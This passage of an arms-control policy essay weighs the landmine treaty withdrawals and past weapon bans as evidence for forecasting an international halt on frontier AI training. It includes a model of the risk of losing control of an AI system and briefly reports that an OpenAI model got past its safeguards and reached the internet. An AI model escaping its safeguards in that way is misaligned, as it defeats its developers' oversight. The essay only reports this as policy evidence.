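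The countries that left also differed from other members before the war. None had joined by 1999, when the treaty took effect. Lithuania ratified it in 2003, Estonia joined in 2004, Latvia in 2005, and Finland and Poland waited until 2012. They may have been close to staying out all along, so that a small change was enough to make them leave.

Lebanon joined the Mine Ban Treaty during the same period. It had for years given its security situation as a reason to stay out, but it acceded on 1 May 2026, in the middle of an armed conflict (Human Rights Watch, *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). War alone does not drive governments away from the treaty. But Lebanon may have had little to give up, since it says it has never produced or exported mines, and many of its people live with the ones already in its soil.

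### More useful mines or a more dangerous neighbour?

The timing fits the claim that countries left the mine treaty because mines had come to seem more useful. No member had withdrawn before 2025, and the first to leave did so after the largest European war since 1945 began, fearing that they would be attacked next. But in their official reasons, these countries mostly cited Russia and rarely discussed how well mines work.

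Suppose mines would be worth *v* to a country in a war, the chance of war is *q*, and *c* measures the harm to its reputation and the danger to civilians if it leaves the treaty. The country leaves if *qv* is greater than *c*. With *v* at 100 and *c* at 3, a 1% chance of war gives mines an expected value of 1, and the country stays. If the chance rises to 5%, the expected value rises to 5, and it leaves. It would also leave if the chance stayed at 1% and mines became five times as effective, so the withdrawal alone doesn't show which of the two changed.

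Earlier statements by the armed forces help to show whether new evidence about how mines perform led to the withdrawals. In June 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces wrote that they did not regard anti-personnel mines as a critical and necessary capability. Latvia's armed forces advised against withdrawing from the mine ban treaty in January 2024, and their commander said there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems than landmines". In December 2024 the commander of Estonia's forces told a parliamentary committee that his country currently had no need to leave. The Latvian and Estonian assessments came after the minefields of Russia's Surovikin Line had slowed Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. Estonia's defence minister recommended withdrawal only three months after the Estonian assessment, so new evidence about how mines perform is unlikely to have been the main cause.

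The armed forces may have changed their minds, or governments may have overruled them. Finland reviewed the matter in March 2025 but did not publish the result. The United States announced in November 2024 that it would send Ukraine anti-personnel mines for the first time. That announcement may have made the weapon look more valuable, or only more acceptable. Delval and Rogers suggest a further reason for the withdrawals, that announcing them could itself help deter Russia.

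The treaty's rule on withdrawal also gave governments a reason to leave early. Ukraine's neighbours could see from its position that they could leave lawfully only while they were at peace. A government that thought it would probably not need mines, but wanted the option, had to withdraw before it knew whether it would need them. That fits the Finnish prime minister's explanation, and it means that withdrawal does not prove that a government thought highly of mines.

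Some of this dispute is about what "military utility" means. A weapon's utility depends on the state using it, and a state that expects an invasion has more use for almost any defensive weapon. In that sense the threat did raise the utility of mines to Finland. But a threat can also weaken a ban for reasons unrelated to the weapon, such as voters losing patience with treaties or a government wanting to show resolve. Those effects belong to *t* in the first equation, and we cannot tell from the withdrawals how large they were.

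Russia had never joined the treaty, so its absence does not explain the timing of the exits. The argument about one-sided limits was as true when these countries joined as when they left. When two rivals share a ban, each has a reason to stay because leaving would free the other to rearm. Estonia and Finland had no such bargain with Russia to lose, so their exits are better evidence about one-sided restraint than about agreements between rivals.

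Domestic politics can change policy without any change in the weapon or the threat. Abramson recounts that American presidents have gone back and forth on whether to join the treaty. The Biden administration restricted the use of mines in 2022, and on 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that would let American forces use them anywhere. The war in Ukraine may have influenced him, but a change of president is at least as likely an explanation.

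### Keeping a ban and reaching one

The withdrawals are evidence about whether states keep a ban, not about whether they can agree on one. A member that leaves must give notice and face criticism, and if it has destroyed its stockpile it must buy or build a new one. These obstacles can keep a government in a ban that it would no longer sign. Of the 162 remaining members, 157 report having no stockpiled anti-personnel mines.

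Members can also be weakly committed to a treaty, so a rise in a weapon's utility is not the only reason they fail to comply. Ukraine missed its June 2010 deadline for destroying its stockpile, years before Russia first attacked it in 2014. Greece has been in breach of the same duty since 2008, though it has not been invaded.

Crootof expects an earlier rule on a weapon to help a later one unless technology has made the weapon more useful in the meantime. The history of aerial bombing only partly supports this. The 1899 ban did not last once aircraft improved, but the idea behind the 1907 rule, that some targets are off limits, did last, and governments wrote it into the 1977 agreement.

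### Bans that held while the weapon improved

Both of these cases are well known because the restraint failed, as did the treaties on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles. A fair test should also include weapons that became more useful while the ban on them held. Those cases get less attention because historians and journalists have little to report when a ban keeps working.

Leaving them out can create a pattern from nothing. Suppose there are 32 bans, and technology makes the weapon more useful in 24 of them:

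| | Ban collapsed | Ban held | Share that collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon became more useful | 6 | 18 | 25% |
| Weapon did not | 2 | 6 | 25% |

The weapon had become more useful in six of the eight cases where a ban collapsed (75%), and in the same share of cases where the ban held. Most weapons improve over the decades, so an improvement before a collapse is little evidence by itself that the improvement destroyed the ban.

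Blinding lasers may be a case where a ban held even as the weapon became more useful. Lasers have become cheaper and more powerful since governments banned blinding ones in 1995, and Scharre and Lamberth judge that the ban has worked remarkably well. But dazzlers, which impair vision only temporarily, have improved too, so the banned lasers may be no more useful to an army than before.

The expanding bullet comes close in a different way. In the 1890s British soldiers in the colonies found that their new Lee–Enfield rifle made small wounds that seldom killed at once, so Britain began making a bullet that expanded on impact. At The Hague in 1899 its delegate defended the bullet as necessary in colonial wars, but most other governments voted to ban it. By 1907 Britain had accepted the ban because it worried about its reputation, although some officers still wanted the bullet. The government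 had come to see a need for the bullet within the previous decade, and there was no sign that the need had gone when it gave the bullet up.

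## How much weight should AI forecasts put on the pattern?

Some researchers and campaigners want governments to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems. Developers train a new model using large amounts of data and thousands of specialised chips. A halt would forbid training beyond some limit but could leave existing models in use. If states give up only the weapons they can do without, a halt looks hopeless, because the leading powers expect AI to have great military value.

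### How writers apply the record to AI

Scharre and Lamberth studied past arms control to judge the prospects for controlling AI. They concluded that a ban on all military uses is probably infeasible, but that states might limit particular ones. Their later article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI to electricity and likens a ban on all AI to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". States of that period did negotiate over particular products of industry, such as submarines and gas shells.

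The article repeats that arms control mostly succeeds with weapons that are "not especially valuable". Yet it expects trouble with AI for three main reasons: the technology has countless civilian uses, nobody knows how armies will end up using it, and compliance would be hard to check. A technology of modest military value could have all three problems.

Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, applied his six traits to these weapons and found that some favoured regulation and others did not. He thought states were unlikely to accept binding rules or a ban in the immediate future. Ten years later they still had not, so his forecast has held up. But his main reason was uncertainty about how effective the weapons would be. Lamberth and Scharre point out that states unsure about a new technology often keep the option of using it. That uncertainty might shrink as armies learn what the weapons can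 do, whereas the utility law predicts more resistance to limits if the weapons turn out to work well.

Other writers give the pattern more weight. Lena Trabucco, who researches military law, writes in an essay for the Hoover Institution that when a technology becomes central to military power, "efforts to ban it usually collapse". She does not name any bans that collapsed, and she considers the two she examines closely, on expanding bullets and chemical weapons, at least partly successful.

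*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on why rivals fail to coordinate, compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions. It attributes restraint over chemical and biological weapons partly to their "limited strategic value", and rates AI's value as "extreme". Hindsight may have influenced the low rating for chemical and biological weapons, and the Soviet Union did not share that view. The paper also rates nuclear weapons as highly valuable, yet counts them among the cases of substantial coordination. Its economic argument is stronger. Landmines and gas shells had no civilian customers, but a government that halted AI training would give up expected growth as well as military power.

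The lawyer Natalie Nunn reads the record differently in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026). The CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states banned blinding lasers and restricted mines and incendiary weapons. Nunn argues that its rules worked when governments drew a clear line early, before armies depended on the weapon. She counts the rules on blinding lasers and on fragments invisible to X-rays as successes, and cites mines, which armies already held in bulk, as a case where governments acted late.

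We cannot separate the effect of timing from that of military usefulness in her cases, because the weapons that states banned early were also ones that armies hardly needed. The 1899 ban on gas shells is evidence against her argument, since it was early and fairly precise but failed to keep gas out of the First World War. She also concedes that humanitarian gains are fragile once a weapon seems useful, and cites the withdrawals from the mine treaty.

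Supporters of a halt choose other precedents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty against building AI that far surpasses people. Its notes discuss the 1963 treaty that ended American and Soviet nuclear tests everywhere but underground, and the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons. Those agreements restrained weapons of the highest military value, but they left both superpowers with large arsenals. They are better precedents for capping the largest training runs than for renouncing advanced AI.

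*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also starts from nuclear arms control, and argues that existing methods cannot cope with the most advanced models, so AI researchers and diplomats must develop new ones together. If the lack of methods is the main obstacle, technical progress could improve the odds of an agreement without making AI any less useful. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot, though a forecaster who agrees may still doubt that they will.

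### Three forecasts

A forecast about a halt combines three: that governments seriously attempt one, that the attempt succeeds, and that the halt lasts.

The best evidence on the first is how earlier weapons reached the agenda. In 1921 American planners dismissed the abolition of whole types of weapon as hopeless, but fear of the atomic bomb later brought governments into talks. Carpenter's research suggests that forecasters should watch whether well-connected organisations take up the cause. Governments may also try more than once. Lamberth and Scharre count over 15 meetings on arms control among the leading military powers between 1868 and 1938.

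The second forecast depends on how a weapon's military usefulness affects the outcome once talks have begun. The failures over submarines and the Baruch Plan are evidence against a halt, while the limits on battleships and missiles are evidence for a halt that states can check safely. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a more tempting weapon needs better monitoring, so the forecast should depend heavily on the inspection methods available at the time.

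The second forecast should also rise if an attempt begins, because talks over something so valuable suggest strong political will, unless the country proposing them mainly wants to disarm its rivals.

The Washington limits on battleships lasted about 14 years, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty 30 and the INF Treaty 32. No member left the mine treaty for a quarter of a century. If a halt is meant to give researchers ten years to learn how to control advanced AI systems, any of these durations would be long enough. The record on militarily useful weapons gives much less reason to expect that a permanent halt would last.

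These durations may be too hopeful for AI. Japan needed years to build battleships after it left the naval treaties, but a developer with idle chips could start a large training run as soon as a halt ended. Lamberth and Scharre also cite James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that a violation by one side nearly always led to violations by the other. He studied the laws of war, so the finding may not apply in peacetime, but it suggests that one large breach could end a halt quickly.

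To estimate the chance of a lasting halt, a forecaster has to multiply three chances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a serious attempt within ten years is 40%, that an attempt has a 5% chance of success, and that a successful halt has a 60% chance of lasting long enough. The chance of a lasting halt is then 1.2%. If an attempt has a 23% chance of success instead, the chance of a lasting halt is 5.5%. A forecaster could estimate either 5% or 23% from nearly the same historical record.

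### How six attempts can lead to different forecasts

Suppose a forecaster thinks two views are equally likely. If the utility law is right, attempts to restrain highly useful technology succeed 2% of the time, while on a rival view they succeed 30% of the time. Before looking at any history, she therefore gives an attempt a (2 + 30) / 2 = 16% chance of success.

She then learns of six independent attempts, all of which failed. The chance of six failures is

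0.98⁶ = 88.6% if the law is right,

0.70⁶ = 11.8% if the rival view is right.

Because she started with equal confidence in the two views, her new confidence in the law is its share of the total:

0.886 / (0.886 + 0.118) = 88%.

That leaves 12% for the rival view. Her forecast for the next attempt averages the two success rates, weighted by her confidence in each:

0.88 × 2% + 0.12 × 30% ≈ 5%.

If the six attempts belong to three lineages and count as only three independent failures, the same steps give a forecast of about 9%. If the six are independent but she accepts one as a success, the chance of five failures and one success, in a given order, is 0.98⁵ × 0.02 = 1.8% under the law and 0.70⁵ × 0.30 = 5.0% under the rival view. The evidence then favours the rival view, and her forecast rises to about 23%.

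| What she accepts as the record | Confidence in the law | Forecast for the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 16% |
| Six independent failures | 88% | 5% |
| Three independent failures | 73% | 9% |
| Five failures and one success | 26% | 23% |

The single success matters so much because a success is 15 times as likely under the rival view as under the law (30% against 2%), while a failure is only 1.4 times as likely under the law as under the rival view (98% against 70%). It therefore takes about eight failures to offset the evidence from one success.

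Historians disagree about whether treaties that eventually ended, such as the INF Treaty, were successes. Someone who thinks a ban must be permanent to succeed will call the INF Treaty a failure, but a forecaster asking whether a halt could last a decade should count it as a success. The forecaster has to judge past cases by the same standard as the event she is forecasting. Many people who argue from the record instead count a treaty as a failure because it eventually ended, and then use it as evidence that no treaty could begin.

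Some cases may be too ambiguous to classify. If the evidence about the sixth attempt would look the same whether the attempt had succeeded or failed, it can't help her choose between the two views, and she should leave that attempt out. The other five attempts, all failures, give a forecast of about 6%.

Her forecast also depends on how confident she was in the law to begin with. If theoretical arguments had made her 90% confident in it, she would forecast about 2% after six failures, and about 9% after five failures and one success. The two success rates are also invented, and with so few cases, a rival view with a rate of 10% would be much harder to tell apart from the law.

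Even the lowest of these forecasts is for a single attempt. After six failures, she gives the next attempt about a 5% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of the next five succeeds is about 18%, assuming the attempts are independent given the true success rate. Most of that 18% comes from the possibility that the rival view is right.

### Is a training halt like a weapon ban?

The example assumes that AI belongs in the same class as the six earlier technologies, but a halt on AI would apply to a stage of development. Lamberth and Scharre note that the treaties of 1868 to 1936 restricted weapons or their use, and that none tried to stop the spread of the underlying science, such as chemistry. A limit on training is closer to a limit on nuclear tests, which keeps states from improving a weapon they already have. Scharre and Lamberth rate the nuclear test agreements as generally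 successful, so a forecaster who chooses that comparison will start from a higher probability.

Because AI is so generally useful, companies as well as armies would resist a halt. But that usefulness also makes a halt easier, since armies could still use existing models and would give up only the improvement that the next ones would have brought. That improvement may be small for sorting satellite images, but very large if the next models could plan campaigns or break into enemy networks.

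Only a few states may have to agree, as was also true of the missile treaties of 1972 and 1987. Lamberth and Scharre expect any general agreement on military AI to involve many parties because the technology is so widespread. But training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and a few countries dominate their production. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in late 2026 that two countries and a limited number of companies hold most of the capacity to turn AI into a weapon, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

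Rivals can still disagree about when to stop. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. A halt would preserve that gap, which gives China a reason to refuse until it catches up. The Soviet Union may have had the same reason in 1964, when the United States was ahead in missiles and proposed freezing their numbers.

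The most unusual argument for treating a halt differently concerns control. Armies want weapons that do what they are told. If a system is worth *g* to its owner while it stays under control, costs the owner *l* if it does not, and has a chance *r* of escaping control, it is worth

(1 − *r*)*g* − *rl*

on average. With *g* at 100 and *l* at 400, the system is worth 75 if the chance of losing control is 5%, and nothing if the chance is 20%. Above that, its owner would be better off without it, even if no treaty forbade it.

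This makes a halt more likely only if governments agree about *r*. If one government puts the risk at 25% and its rival puts it at 5%, only the first will want to stop. Biological weapons are a discouraging precedent. Nixon renounced them partly because their effects might be uncontrollable, but the Soviet Union secretly built more.

Judged by expected military value, an AI halt is again one of the hard cases. Trump told reporters on 20 November 2026 that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to CBS News as cited in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's term for AI. Hindsight cannot have influenced the remark, but he made it in public and was talking about economic as well as military competition.

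Compliance would be hard to check by inspecting weapons, because one that runs on advanced software can look just like one that does not, and an army can change the software after inspectors leave. Once someone has trained a model, others can copy it, and running it takes far less computing power than training it. For these reasons, Lamberth and Scharre think training is the best stage to control access through chips, which are physical objects that governments can count.

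The 2025 draft treaty takes this approach. It measures training by the number of arithmetic operations, although according to its notes a limit based on what models can do would be preferable. It would monitor runs of more than 10²² operations, which 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete in about a week. It would also forbid more than 10²³ operations of further training on models that existed when the treaty took effect. Inspectors could look at the data used in monitored runs, under restrictions meant to protect it.

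A limit on chips is harder to verify the lower it is set, because 16 chips are much easier to hide than a data centre with thousands. The limit would also have to fall over time. Lamberth and Scharre report that between 2012 and 2021 the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months. If other kinds of AI improved as fast, developers could match a forbidden model after three years with a sixteenth of the computing power. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, but that research would be much harder to detect than a data centre.

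Inspection could also expose secrets, the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, because a data centre used for training may hold military plans or commercial information. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that future software might confirm what a program does without revealing private information. If engineers can make that work, inspectors could verify a halt without exposing secrets, much as the factory sensor allowed under the INF Treaty. Without it, negotiations over a halt would look more like the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons.

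### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The talks on autonomous weapons test how states respond to proposed limits on AI that armies already want. Governments discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and a group of experts drafted elements of a possible agreement. Before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

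The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules for autonomous weapons, but the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, which both develop such weapons, for blocking stronger language. Under the new mandate, experts will recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

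The split between countries fits the utility law. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported negotiations, while some of the powers with the most advanced weapons resisted. But the CCW works by consensus, so a few governments can, for any reason, block what most want. Disputes over procedure also stopped the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the existing convention, a task unrelated to the usefulness of AI.

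The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as Canada and its partners did with mines, but the main developers might not join. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Armies could keep some valuable systems under such rules, including ones aimed at vehicles or missiles, so a later historian might again conclude that states gave up only what they did not need.

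A researcher compiling attempts at arms control in December 2026 should list these talks as unfinished. It is too early to count them as a failure, and the new mandate should not count as a success because it is an agreement to keep talking rather than an agreement on restraint.

### The American–Chinese dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, though the American one says "super intelligence" throughout. Neither quoted passage limits what either country may build. Before the leaders met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according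 to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could later help with verification, but a government can adopt them and still train larger models.

Trump and Xi went a little further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

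This rule restricts use, and on Bessent's account it does so loosely. Neither side gives up a weapon, and the word "major" leaves room for autonomous drones in smaller attacks. Generals have their own reasons to want a person in charge of starting a war, so the leaders may have promised only what their armed forces would have done anyway. The rule would also be hard to verify, since a rival cannot see who or what made a decision inside a command centre. For a forecaster, it is a sign that the two governments can agree on something about military AI, but very weak evidence that they could agree to stop training it.

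Bessent presented the agreement as separate from the race for supremacy, in which he wanted American companies to stay ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Those restrictions might slow AI training in China, but they are one country's attempt to hold back another, and China opposed them. They could make a joint halt harder by giving China a stronger reason to build its own chips, which would be harder for foreign governments to track.

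### Proposals to slow development

Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for more restraint than the US government has offered. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving the government the power to temporarily halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. He also wanted Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how far AI may surpass people, saying that even a system that follows instructions could become impossible to control.

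Anthropic and OpenAI have both already accepted some delay. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one got past its safeguards and reached the internet, and said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. These decisions support the idea that developers may value a system less when they doubt they can control it. But the delays were short, and the companies could end them whenever they chose.

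Other governments proposed international rules in the same week. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told Parliament on 30 November that he would use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester" accord in 2027. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the plan would require developers to report risks and let independent experts evaluate their models, and would preserve people's ability to intervene when a system strays from its goals. It does not aim to stop development. On 1 December, Hungary's technology minister said the European Union should initiate a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

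None of these plans is a serious attempt at an international halt. The British accord would let training continue within agreed limits on risk, and Amodei's proposal would apply to developers under American law. A domestic halt would need no inspectors abroad, but it would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei called even six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. He also backed tighter export controls on advanced chips. If those controls held China back, the United States would have more room to slow down.
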